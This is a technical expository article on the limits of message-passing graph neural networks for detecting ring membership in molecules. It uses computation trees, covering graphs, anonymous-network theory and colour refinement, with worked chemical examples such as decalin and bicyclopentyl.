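# Why message-passing graph neural networks cannot reliably detect ring membership

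## Graphs, rings and message passing

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Molecules suit these models well because their atoms and bonds form a graph, and social networks and power grids form graphs too. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) calls these models the default for such relational data. Most of them use message passing, in which each point has a vector of numbers that the network repeatedly recomputes from the point's own vector and those of its neighbours.

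Whether an atom sits on a ring is a basic fact of chemistry, and a short classical algorithm can determine it for every atom of a molecule in one sweep. A standard message-passing network may be unable to do so, because it can compute the same vector for an atom on a ring and an atom on no ring. When that happens, no amount of training will make its answers for the two atoms differ. *Graph convolutions that can finally model local structure* (2020), a paper on predicting molecular properties, called the failure to detect rings properly "a major limitation" for molecular graphs.

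### Rings and bridges

Toluene, a common solvent, is the example here. Without its hydrogens, which chemistry software usually omits, toluene has seven carbon atoms, six in a ring and one methyl carbon attached to the ring. The atoms are the nodes of a graph and the bonds are its edges. Both can carry features, such as an atom's element or a bond's type. The degree of a node is its number of edges, so the methyl carbon has degree 1, the ring carbon attached to it has degree 3, and the other five carbons have degree 2.

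A ring, which graph theorists call a cycle, is a closed path that repeats no node except the first. May and Steinbeck (2014) use this definition for an open-source chemistry library in *Efficient ring perception for the Chemistry Development Kit*. It counts more rings than a chemist would draw. Naphthalene, for example, is two hexagons that share a bond, but its ten-atom outline is also a ring. A node or edge has ring membership if it lies on at least one ring, so the extra rings make no difference to membership. Every atom of naphthalene's outline, for instance, already lies on a hexagon.

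A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects its part of the graph, and an edge lies on a ring exactly when it is not a bridge. Removing a ring edge leaves its two ends connected through the rest of the ring. Conversely, if another path connects the two ends of an edge, that path and the edge together form a ring. An atom is therefore on a ring exactly when at least one of its bonds is not a bridge. In toluene the only bridge is the bond to the methyl carbon. A bond between two ring atoms can still be a bridge, as in biphenyl, where a single bond joins two benzene rings.

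The classical algorithm is a depth-first search. It starts at any atom and walks along the bonds, numbering each atom on first arrival and backing up when no unvisited neighbour is left. For each atom, it also records the lowest number reachable by following the walk onward through zero or more bonds, without backing up, and then taking at most one bond that the walk left unused. A bond that the walk used is a bridge exactly when the recorded value of its later atom exceeds the number of its earlier atom, because then no other path connects the atoms beyond the bond to the rest. Unused bonds lie on rings.

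In toluene, starting from the methyl carbon, the algorithm numbers that atom 1 and the ring carbons 2 to 7 in order. Atom 7 has an unused bond to atom 2, so the algorithm records a 2 for every ring carbon. The methyl bond runs from atom 1 to atom 2, and the value recorded for atom 2 is greater than 1, so the bond is a bridge. The next bond runs from atom 2 to atom 3, and the value recorded for atom 3 is not greater than 2, so the bond is on a ring.

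The computation grows only linearly with the size of the molecule. May and Steinbeck's version, also a single depth-first search, marked the ring atoms and bonds of 1.3 million structures from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor, including about eight seconds to convert the data format. Whether an atom is in a ring is not trivial to guess, because 97.3% of structures in the PubChem database in August 2013 contained a ring, but only 59.3% of the non-hydrogen atoms were in one.

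### The message-passing update

Write $N(v)$ for the neighbours of node $v$, and $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector of $v$ after $t$ rounds. This vector is the node's embedding. At the start, $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's input features. Each round, or layer, then computes

$$m_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\Big(\{\!\{\,(h_v^{(t-1)},\,h_u^{(t-1)},\,e_{uv}) : u\in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big),\qquad h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\,m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

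Here $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and the double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which repeats count but order does not. AGG (aggregate) and UPD (update) are functions with trainable weights. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) named the scheme, with AGG as a sum of one message per neighbour, and showed that at least eight earlier models fitted the scheme. The paper's own variant predicted 11 of 13 quantum-mechanical properties of small organic molecules to within the error that chemists accept, which helps explain why the approach spread.

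In this formula, AGG receives a node's neighbours as an unordered collection, and every node uses the same AGG and UPD. These constraints keep predictions from depending on how the atoms are numbered, which is arbitrary. Four atoms can be numbered in 24 ways, and a network whose output depended on the numbering could predict several boiling points for one substance. Renumbering the nodes should therefore leave a prediction about the whole graph unchanged and renumber the predictions about single nodes in the same way, a property called equivariance. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, writes the whole-graph condition as $F(PAP^\top, PX)=F(A,X)$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge, $X$ is the table of node features, and $P$ is any permutation of the nodes. Using the same functions at every node also lets one trained network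 run on molecules of any size.

The final answer of the depth-first search meets the same condition, because it is the same from any starting atom, but the steps do not. The search picks one starting atom, visits neighbours one at a time, and gives every atom its own number, and a message-passing layer can do none of these things.

Two particular networks recur throughout the literature on this subject. The graph convolutional network, or GCN, comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its rule for one node, with $d_v$ for the degree of $v$, is

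$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\;W^{(t)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

Each layer has its own trainable matrix $W^{(t)}$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The fraction scales down each contribution according to the degrees of the sending and receiving nodes, with 1 added to each degree because every node also counts as its own neighbour. The sum is close to an average, though the fractions need not add up to one.

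The graph isomorphism network, or GIN, is the work of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*. It replaces the average by a sum and puts a small neural network behind it:

$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(t)})\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a stack of matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions between them. The number $\epsilon$, either trainable or fixed, sets the node's own vector apart from its neighbours'. Xu and colleagues chose a sum because a mean discards the number of neighbours and a maximum discards repeats. They proved that their design can tell apart as many graphs as any network of this kind can, which is as many as a classical procedure called colour refinement can tell apart.

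### One layer by hand

Butane has four carbons in a chain, and in this example each atom's input is the number 1. The GCN's weight $W$ is also 1. Atom 1 has degree 1 and its neighbour has degree 2, so its new value is $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.91$. Atom 2 gets $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.07$. In the GIN, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the sum is 2 at the ends of the chain and 3 in the middle. The small network then subtracts 2, replaces negative values with 0 and multiplies by 5.

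| Atom | GCN | Plain mean | GIN, sum only | GIN, full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With these weights, the GIN layer flags the interior atoms of the chain. The plain mean is included because Xu and colleagues simplify the GCN to a mean in their analysis. A mean of ones is one, so this simplified version gives the end and interior atoms the same value, whereas Kipf and Welling's normalisation gives them different values.

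Replacing atom 4 with an oxygen, whose input is 2, turns the molecule into propanol. The GIN sums become 2, 3, 4 and 3. Atoms 2 and 4 now have the same value, although atom 2 is a carbon between two carbons and atom 4 is an oxygen next to one carbon. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 gives 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 3.2, so the two atoms have different values. A neighbouring oxygen would still add as much as two neighbouring carbons, which is why real inputs use a vector with a separate slot for each element. Atom 1 has the same value as in butane because one layer carries information across only one bond. The oxygen is three bonds away, so it first affects atom 1 in the third layer.

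To predict a property of the whole molecule, a network needs a readout after the last layer. This function combines all node embeddings into one vector and, like AGG, does not depend on their order. For the GIN layer on butane, a sum readout gives 10 and a mean readout gives 2.5. Predicting whether an atom is in a ring needs no readout, because a small classifier turns each atom's final embedding into a yes or no. For a bond, the classifier takes the embeddings of both end atoms. Two atoms with equal embeddings therefore get the same answer, as do two bonds whose end atoms have matching embeddings.

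Closing butane's four carbons into a ring gives cyclobutane, where the same GIN layer gives every atom the embedding 5, which is also the embedding of atom 2 in butane. A second layer separates the two cases because atom 2 of butane is next to an end atom and no atom of cyclobutane is, but adding layers does not always separate such cases.

### Representation, training and generalisation

A network can get rings wrong for three reasons, which are often conflated. First, there may be no setting of its weights that gives the right answers. This is a limit of the network's expressivity, meaning the set of functions it can represent. Second, such a setting may exist, but training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on examples, may not find it. Third, training may succeed on the examples, but the network may still fail on new graphs. *Survey on Generalization Theory for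 Graph Neural Networks* (2025) further distinguishes between new graphs from the same source as the training set and graphs of a somewhat different kind, and calls the second case extrapolation.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside chemistry, in which networks compute the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. If the source is not marked, no message-passing network can approximate these distances, whatever its weights. On random graphs of 64 nodes, a standard network's error stayed near 0.97, while the error of a network that could mark nodes fell to about 0.0035. If the source is marked and each node takes a minimum over its neighbours, $K$ layers can reproduce $K$ steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm exactly, so representation no longer limits the network.

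Wittig and colleagues prove that a network trained on $K+1$ graphs, all of them simple chains, also approximates the distances on graphs of any size if its training loss is close enough to the minimum. They do not prove that the usual training methods reach such a loss, but in their experiments training worked well, and the error did not grow between test graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes.

Scores on ring tasks seldom separate the causes so clearly. In *Path-Augmented Graph Transformer Network*, Chen, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2019) drew pairs of atoms from 5,769 molecules with at least two rings each and trained a graph convolutional network to predict whether both atoms lay in the same ring. Half the test pairs did, and the network classified 91.6% of the test pairs correctly. That accuracy alone is equally consistent with a network that cannot represent the answer and relies on regularities of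 common molecules, and with a capable network that needed more training.

Message-passing networks cannot reliably detect ring membership mainly because of limits on what they can represent, and such limits can be established by proof but not by a test score. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives two different molecules for which message passing produces the same output whatever its parameters. Theory is also further along on representation than on generalisation and optimisation, the study of what training finds, which *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes as "severely understudied".

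Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) question this focus on expressivity in *What Expressivity Theory Misses*. They argue that most real-world tasks rarely need more than basic message passing can represent, and that a yes-or-no verdict under idealised assumptions is a poor guide to what networks do in practice. Their criticism is fair for positive verdicts, because the existence of suitable weights is weak evidence that training will find them. But a negative verdict means that no weights give the right answer, so neither better training nor more data will help.

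## What a node can see of its graph

To prove that no choice of weights lets the network detect ring membership, it is enough to find a node on a ring and a node on no ring that have the same embedding for every choice of weights. Such pairs are easy to construct once we know that a node's embedding depends only on a tree that grows by one level per layer.

### The computation tree

Each layer passes information across one edge, so the information that reaches a node can be written out layer by layer as a tree, called the node's computation tree. Jegelka defines it recursively. The depth-0 tree of a node $v$ is a single point labelled with $v$'s input features. The depth-$t$ tree has a root with the same label and, for each neighbour $u$ of $v$, a branch that is the depth-$(t-1)$ tree of $u$. If the graph's edges have features, the tree's edges carry them too.

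In the toluene example, the methyl carbon is atom 1 and the ring carbons are atoms 2 to 7. The root of the tree is atom 1, and its only child is atom 2. The children of atom 2 are atoms 1, 3 and 7, because a node's neighbours include the one from which the branch arrived. At the next level, atom 1 has child 2, atom 3 has children 2 and 4, and atom 7 has children 2 and 6. This depth-3 tree has ten positions, four of which are copies of atom 2, and atom 5 does not appear. Each position corresponds to a walk from the root, which is a route along edges that may repeat nodes. The labels hold only input features, not the atom numbers used here, so every position is labelled "carbon", perhaps with a hydrogen count.

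If the depth-$L$ trees of two nodes match, the nodes have the same embedding after $L$ layers, for every choice of weights. The proof is by induction on $L$. With no layers, a node's embedding is its input, which is the label of the root, so matching trees give equal embeddings. Now suppose the claim holds for $L-1$ layers and the depth-$L$ trees of $v$ and $w$ match. Removing the lowest level leaves matching trees of depth $L-1$, so $v$ and $w$ have equal embeddings after $L-1$ layers. The branches of the two trees also pair off into matching trees of depth $L-1$, so the paired neighbours have equal embeddings after $L-1$ layers. AGG therefore receives the same multiset at both nodes, and UPD receives the same two arguments, so $v$ and $w$ have equal embeddings after $L$ layers.

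So the output of $L$ layers depends only on the first $L$ levels of the tree. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) states equivalently that an $L$-layer network produces the same output for a node whether it runs on the graph or on the node's tree, cut off at depth $L$ or deeper. Conversely, *On the approximation capability of GNNs in node classification/regression tasks* (2021) reports that suitable networks can store a complete code of the tree in the embedding. An embedding can therefore contain at most the tree, and a good design encodes all of it.

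A ring leaves little trace in such a tree. If the atoms of a six-membered ring are numbered 1 to 6, the tree rooted at atom 1 has atoms 2 and 6 as its children, each of those has two children, and so on without end. A ring of three atoms or of sixty would give the same tree. Without the walks that turn straight back, the tree is a path that runs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and onward in one direction and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6 and onward in the other. Atom 1 appears again six steps from the root, but it has the same label as every other position on the path, so nothing marks it as the root. Jegelka traces the major weaknesses of message passing to this inability to identify a node as the origin of a message.

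If the tree leaves out walks that go straight back along the edge they just took, mathematicians call it the universal cover of the graph. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, give the example of a three-membered and a six-membered ring, which both unroll into the same infinite path. Unrolling a graph that is already a tree reproduces it, but any ring makes the universal cover infinite.

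### A ring and a long chain

Suppose a network has $L$ layers and each atom's input consists of its element and its number of hydrogens. The network then gives every carbon in cyclohexane the same embedding as the middle carbon of a straight chain of $2L+3$ carbons. Each carbon in cyclohexane has two hydrogens and two carbon neighbours. The chain's end atoms are $L+1$ bonds from the middle, one bond beyond the network's reach, and every atom within reach also has two hydrogens and two carbon neighbours. The trees of the two carbons therefore match down to level $L$. For three layers the chain is nonane, and for five layers it is tridecane.

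The chain length needed to mislead the network depends slightly on the input features. If they contain only the element, a three-layer GIN cannot distinguish the middle carbon of heptane from a carbon in cyclohexane, because heptane's end carbons appear at the lowest level of the tree, where only their labels count. For a GCN, the chain must still be as long as nonane, because the GCN's normalisation also depends on the end carbons' lower degree.

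Adding a fourth layer resolves this case, because the middle atom of nonane then receives the information that the end carbons have three hydrogens, while every carbon in cyclohexane has two. Enough layers will distinguish any given chain from the ring, but no fixed number of layers works for all chains. Krebs and Verbitsky show that if two nodes lie in connected graphs of at most $n$ nodes each, and their unrolled trees match to depth $2n-1$, then the trees match at every depth, so more layers cannot help. This bound is nearly tight, because they also construct graphs of $n$ nodes whose trees first differ only after more than $2n-16\sqrt{n}$ levels. Depth is therefore a constraint, but a designer can overcome it for molecules of limited size by adding layers.

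### Two molecules that match at every depth

Dicyclopropylmethane has seven carbons, six in two three-membered rings and one, $m$, in a CH₂ group that joins them. One ring consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the other of $d$, $e$ and $f$, and $m$ is bonded to $a$ and $d$. Carbons $a$ and $d$ have one hydrogen each, and the other five have two each. Carbon $m$ is on no ring, and both of its bonds to other carbons are bridges.

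We now take two copies of the whole molecule, labelled by subscripts, and replace the bonds $b_1c_1$ and $b_2c_2$ with $b_1c_2$ and $b_2c_1$, which connect the copies. We replace the bonds between $e$ and $f$ in the same way. The two triangles that held $a$, $b$ and $c$ merge into a single six-membered ring, $a_1b_1c_2a_2b_2c_1$, and so do the other two triangles. The resulting molecule has fourteen carbons, with two CH₂ links, $m_1$ and $m_2$, joining the two six-membered rings at opposite corners. Unlike $m$ in the original molecule, $m_1$ lies on a ring, the ten-membered ring $m_1a_1b_1c_2a_2m_2d_2e_2f_1d_1$.

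Each atom in the larger molecule has the same neighbours as its original, apart from the subscripts. For example, $b$ has the neighbours $a$ and $c$, and $b_1$ has the neighbours $a_1$ and $c_2$. The larger graph is therefore a covering graph of the smaller one, which means there is a map from the larger graph onto the smaller that preserves edges and sends the neighbours of each node one-to-one onto the neighbours of its image (Casteigts, Métivier and Robson, *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks*, 2021). It is a double cover because it has two copies of every node.

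The trees of $m$ and $m_1$ then match at every depth. Follow one walk in both molecules:

| Step | In the smaller molecule | In the double cover | Input in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $m$ | $m_1$ | carbon, 2 H |
| 1 | $a$ | $a_1$ | carbon, 1 H |
| 2 | $b$ | $b_1$ | carbon, 2 H |
| 3 | $c$ | $c_2$ | carbon, 2 H |
| 4 | $a$ | $a_2$ | carbon, 1 H |
| 5 | $m$ | $m_2$ | carbon, 2 H |

In the smaller molecule the walk goes round a triangle and returns to its start, while in the larger one it ends at the other link. The labels and the number of neighbours are the same at every step. In both molecules, two rounds of a GIN layer without its small network, with $\epsilon=0$ and an input of 1 for every atom, give 11 for the link, 13 for $a$ and 10 for $b$. Bamberger (2022), in *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes*, proves that a node and its copies in a cover have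 the same colour after every round of colour refinement, a procedure that can distinguish the same nodes as message passing. Adding layers therefore never lets the network distinguish $m$ from $m_1$. Since the bonds of $m$ are bridges while those of $m_1$ are on rings, a classifier for bonds fails as well as one for atoms.

The recipe works for any graph. Make $q$ copies $u_1,\dots,u_q$ of every node $u$, choose a permutation $\sigma_{uv}$ of the numbers 1 to $q$ for every edge $uv$, and connect $u_i$ to $v_{\sigma_{uv}(i)}$. Reidemeister proved in 1932 that this produces every cover of a connected graph, and that it is enough to permute the edges outside one spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all nodes without forming a ring (reviewed by Casteigts and colleagues). Dicyclopropylmethane has eight bonds and a spanning tree uses six, so the other two can each run straight or crossed,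 which gives four double covers. Crossing neither bond leaves two separate molecules. Crossing only one gives a six-membered ring with two side chains, and the CH₂ groups are still on no ring. Crossing both puts the CH₂ groups on a ring.

The construction can turn a bridge into ring edges if the bridge has a ring on each side, as the bond between the two halves of biphenyl does. Crossing one ring edge on each side connects the two copies of that side to each other. Removing one copy of the bridge then leaves the graph connected through the other, so neither copy is a bridge any longer. A bridge with no ring on one side, such as toluene's methyl bond, stays a bridge in every cover, because the copies of a tree-shaped part remain separate trees.

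Bamberger shows that for a graph with two or more rings, the number of different connected covers grows factorially with the number of copies. Bamberger also built a dataset of such covers and ran several common architectures on it, and none could tell any two of its graphs apart. The theorem guarantees this result for message-passing networks, so the experiment is mainly a check that working code behaves as the theory predicts.

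### One connected graph where every embedding agrees

Some networks add a global readout after each layer and feed the result back to every node. These networks could give the right answers for this pair of molecules. A sum over seven atoms differs from a sum over fourteen, so the embeddings of $m$ and $m_1$ can differ. But that difference would come from the size of the molecules, which has nothing to do with rings.

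The problem can also arise within a single graph. Connecting every pair among four nodes gives the graph $K_4$. Placing a fifth node in the middle of one edge leaves the four original nodes with degree 3 and gives the new one degree 2. Joining the degree-2 nodes of three such five-node blocks to one central node forms a connected graph of 16 nodes, all of degree 3. This graph is not a plausible molecule, but a message-passing network can still take it as input.

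If all nodes have the same input, they all have the same tree, in which every node has three branches. All 16 embeddings are therefore identical after every layer. In the GIN sum with inputs of 1, for example, every node has the value 4 after the first layer, 16 after the second and 64 after the third. A global readout adds the same vector to every node, so the embeddings remain identical. But the 15 nodes in the blocks are all on rings, while the centre is on none because its three edges are bridges. Since the network gives every node the same answer, it must misclassify either the centre or the other 15 nodes. If it answers "ring" for every node, its accuracy on this graph is 94%.

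### Four premises and what happens without them

The argument uses four facts, some more important to it than others: all nodes use the same rule, a node's neighbours have no order, nodes have no identifiers, and matching positions in the two trees have equal inputs.

The proof still holds when the shared rule is relaxed considerably. Each layer may have its own weights, since the proof compares the trees one level at a time. The rule may also depend on a node's element or degree, because a node and its copy agree in both. Krebs and Verbitsky describe networks of processors in which only processors of equal degree must run the same program and each has unlimited computing power, and the impossibility remains. Wider vectors and larger neural networks inside AGG and UPD therefore don't help. The argument would fail if the rule depended on a node's place in the numbering, such as special weights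 for atom 5, but that place would then serve as an identifier, and the network would no longer be equivariant.

*Weak Models of Distributed Computing, with Connections to Modal Logic* (Hella, Järvisalo and colleagues, 2012) compares seven kinds of algorithm for networks whose nodes number their links in different ways or not at all. An algorithm has to work for every numbering, just as a molecular model has to work for every order of the atoms. Message passing corresponds to the kind in which each node sends the same message to all its neighbours and receives an unordered multiset of messages. Numbering only the incoming links adds no power. Numbering the outgoing links does, because a node can then send different messages to different neighbours. For example, the hub of a star can send the number $i$ along link $i$, which distinguishes the leaf that receives a 1 from the others.

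For the 16-node graph, the outcome depends on the numbering. Call a numbering consistent if a node that sends along its link $i$ also receives that neighbour's replies on link $i$. Hella and colleagues prove that every graph whose nodes all have the same degree has a numbering under which all nodes look alike, but that for graphs like this one such a numbering cannot be consistent. If it were, link $i$ of any node would always be link $f(i)$ of the neighbour, where applying $f$ twice gives back $i$. With three links per node, $f$ must leave at least one number unchanged, and the edges with that number at both ends would pair up all the nodes. No such pairing exists here, because removing the centre leaves three separate blocks of five nodes, each of which would need to pair one node with the centre. A consistent numbering therefore always distinguishes some nodes from others, although the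 lemma does not show that it distinguishes the centre from the rest.

In the pair of molecules, numbering each atom's neighbours does not help, even if the numbering is consistent. If the bonds at each atom of dicyclopropylmethane are numbered in any way and both copies of each atom get the same numbers, the messages at $m$ and $m_1$ still agree. A network might classify these molecules correctly under some other numbering, but not under every numbering. This fits Jegelka's report that networks with numbered links retain most of the limits of ordinary message passing.

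The most important premise is that nodes have no identifiers. If every atom carried its own number, the root's number would reappear six steps from the root in the tree of a six-membered ring, and comparing the first and last numbers of the walk in the table would reveal whether it had returned to the root. Copies in a cover would no longer have equal labels, so the induction would fail at its first step. Remedies that assign unique or random identifiers drop this premise.

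Real data violates the premise of equal inputs more often than any other. Replacing carbon $b$ with nitrogen in the smaller molecule and in both copies of it preserves the match, but replacing only $b_1$ destroys it. Marking a single atom is a systematic way to break the match. Wittig and colleagues define a version of the unrolled tree in which one chosen node has a special label. If that node is $m$ in the smaller molecule and $m_1$ in the larger, the walk in the table ends at a marked atom in one molecule and an unmarked atom in the other, so the trees differ from the fifth level on. Structural encodings also drop the premise of equal inputs, by adding computed facts about the graph to the inputs.

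### Messages that cannot turn back

One possible objection is that the problem comes from the many walks in the trees above that step along an edge and straight back. On a chain, a message that cannot reverse eventually reaches an end atom and stops. It can return to its starting point only by going round a ring, so a network without reversals ought to respond to rings.

Networks of this type exist and are in practical use. Yang, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction*, attach the vectors to directed bonds, so that each bond has one vector for each direction. With $h_{v\to w}$ for the vector on the bond from $v$ to $w$, the update is

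$$h_{v\to w}^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(h_{v\to w}^{(0)}+W\sum_{k\in N(v)\setminus\{w\}}h_{k\to v}^{(t)}\Big).$$

The sum omits $w$, so nothing that came from $w$ goes straight back to it. The stated purpose was to keep such reversals from adding noise to the representation. After the last step, each atom adds up its incoming vectors. The network matched or outperformed all baselines on 11 of 19 public datasets and 15 of 16 proprietary ones.

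The objection is right that a message can return only by going round a ring, but nothing in a returning message identifies it as returning. The covering argument also holds almost unchanged. The covering map pairs the neighbours of a node with those of its copy, including $w$ with its own copy, so omitting $w$ and its copy leaves two collections that still match. Every directed vector in dicyclopropylmethane therefore equals the corresponding vectors in the double cover. In the 16-node graph, every directed edge receives two equal vectors at each step, so the vectors on all 48 directed edges stay equal.

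Such a network can detect whether messages keep arriving. Behind a directed bond, walks without reversals continue forever only if they can reach a ring. This gives a correct test in toluene, which has a single ring. Messages never stop arriving from two neighbours of a ring carbon, but from only one neighbour of the methyl carbon. The test fails in dicyclopropylmethane because $m$ lies between two rings, so messages never stop arriving from either side, just as they would if $m$ were on a ring.

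The result holds beyond these examples. Krebs and Verbitsky note that the trees with and without reversals carry the same information. When cut off at a given depth, the trees of two nodes match in one version exactly when they match in the other. Park, Ryu and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument for their own design in *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks*, saying that other walks already contain whatever a walk with a reversal conveys. They claim instead that their design gives distant nodes more influence on the result and can recover groups of nodes in sparser random graphs than ordinary message passing can.

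Other designs restrict repetition more strictly. *On the Two Sides of Redundancy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the full computation trees with "k-redundant neighborhood trees". Removing repeats other than immediate reversals requires a record of which tree positions are copies of the same node, so the preprocessing introduces identifiers.

The theory is consistent with practice. Yang and colleagues use standard chemistry software to compute whether each bond is in a ring, then give the network the result as an input feature. Their atom and bond features also include aromaticity, which implies ring membership. The network therefore never had to detect rings through its directed messages. *Directed Message Passing Based on Attention for Prediction of Molecular Properties* (2023), which describes a later network with directed messages, warns that rings may disrupt the directed flow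 and advises choosing the number of layers with care.

### Anonymous networks of processors

The idea predates graph neural networks by decades. In 1980 Dana Angluin studied networks of identical processors that have no names, run the same program and exchange messages with their neighbours. The standard task was to elect a leader, meaning that exactly one processor must end up in a distinguished state. According to *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022), Angluin was the first to use covering graphs to prove that some such tasks are impossible.

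For any run of an algorithm on a graph $H$, there is a possible run on a cover $G$ in which every copy of a node behaves exactly as the original does. Casteigts and colleagues call this the lifting lemma. An algorithm that elects one leader on a three-membered ring can therefore elect two on the six-membered ring that covers it, so no algorithm reliably elects a single leader on both. Likewise, a ring-detection algorithm that correctly reports "no ring" at $m$ can wrongly report "no ring" at $m_1$ and $m_2$.

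Angluin's observation also applies to properties of whole networks. Krebs and Verbitsky state that processors can recognise a class of graphs only if every cover of a graph in the class is also in the class. The class of graphs with a bridge fails this condition, because dicyclopropylmethane has two bridges but also has a double cover with none.

Later in the 1980s Masafumi Yamashita and Tsunehiko Kameda began a systematic study of four problems on anonymous networks, including leader election and working out the network's own layout. Their central concept was the "view" of a node, an infinite tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Apart from the numbers on the links, this is the computation tree continued forever. Nancy Norris showed in 1995 that comparing the views of two nodes in the same network of $n$ nodes to depth $n-1$ is enough to determine whether the views are equal.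 Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna connected the two lines of work in 2001 by proving that nodes have equal views exactly when a suitable covering map for directed graphs sends them to the same node.

These processors were more capable than the nodes of a graph neural network because they could number their links, send a different message along each one and perform any computation on what they received. An impossibility proof for them therefore also holds for message passing with any weights. As late as 2022, however, Bamberger knew of no earlier application of covering graphs to graph neural networks.

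## Colour refinement and the exact limit of message passing

Covering graphs supply pairs of nodes that no message-passing network can tell apart, but they don't provide a test for two arbitrary nodes in two given molecules. Colour refinement, an algorithm from the 1960s with no weights to train, provides one. Some message-passing network can separate two nodes if and only if colour refinement gives them different colours in some round.

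### The algorithm

Colour refinement first colours every node according to its input features, so two nodes start with the same colour exactly when their inputs are equal. Without input features, all nodes start with one colour. In each round, every node $v$ then gets a new colour, which depends on its present colour and on the multiset of its neighbours' present colours:

$$c_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\!\{\,c_u^{(t-1)} : u\in N(v)\,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

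HASH can be any rule that gives equal inputs the same new colour and different inputs different colours. The choice of colours doesn't matter, only which nodes share one. If the edges have features, the multiset pairs each neighbour's colour with the feature of the connecting edge.

Since the old colour is part of the input, nodes that differ in colour will also differ in every later round. Groups of same-coloured nodes can therefore split but cannot merge. The algorithm stops after the first round in which no group splits, because further rounds would only rename the colours.

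Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the numbering of their nodes. To compare two graphs, one runs the algorithm on both with the same HASH and counts the nodes of each colour after every round. If any count differs, they are not isomorphic. If all counts agree to the end, the result is inconclusive, and the pseudocode in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* returns "possibly isomorphic".

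The abbreviation 1-WL refers to Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, who published a related procedure in 1968. Higher-dimensional versions colour pairs or longer tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. The chemist H. L. Morgan devised a similar method in 1965 to give each molecule a unique identifier (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2023, *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*). Each atom starts with its degree, and in each round its new value is the sum of its neighbours' values, until the number of different values stops growing. Morgan's values carry less information than colours because they ignore elements and bond types, drop the atom's own previous value, and can be equal even when the neighbours' values differ. The circular fingerprints that chemists now use to search for similar molecules include atom and bond types and keep the results of every round up to a small radius.

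### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

Decalin and bicyclopentyl both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered carbon rings joined by a single bond.

The carbons of both molecules can be numbered so that nine of the eleven bonds are the same: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 6–7, 7–8, 8–9, 9–10 and the central bond 1–6. Decalin also has the bonds 5–6 and 10–1, and bicyclopentyl has 5–1 and 10–6 instead. If all atoms start with colour A, the algorithm runs as follows:

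| Round | Atoms | Neighbours' colours in decalin | Neighbours' colours in bicyclopentyl | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ten | – | – | A |
| 1 | 1, 6 | A, A, A | A, A, A | B |
| 1 | the other eight | A, A | A, A | C |
| 2 | 1, 6 | B, C, C | B, C, C | D |
| 2 | 2, 5, 7, 10 | B, C | B, C | E |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | C, C | C, C | F |
| 3 | 1, 6 | D, E, E | D, E, E | G |
| 3 | 2, 5, 7, 10 | D, F | D, F | H |
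| 3 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | E, F | E, F | I |

The third round splits no group, so the algorithm stops with groups of two, four and four atoms in both molecules. Adding hydrogen counts to the inputs would not help. Atoms 1 and 6 have one hydrogen each and the others have two, so the algorithm would start from the colouring of round 1.

The columns agree because the two molecules differ in only two bonds. In decalin, atom 5 is bonded to atom 6 and atom 10 to atom 1, while in bicyclopentyl, atom 5 is bonded to atom 1 and atom 10 to atom 6. Atoms 1 and 6 have the same colour in every round, and so do atoms 5 and 10, so each atom receives the same colours in both molecules.

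However, the central bond belongs to both hexagons in decalin but to no ring in bicyclopentyl, where it is a bridge. In both molecules, a bond classifier receives the embeddings of atoms 1 and 6. If equal colours force equal embeddings, the classifier must give the same answer for both bonds and be wrong about one of them.

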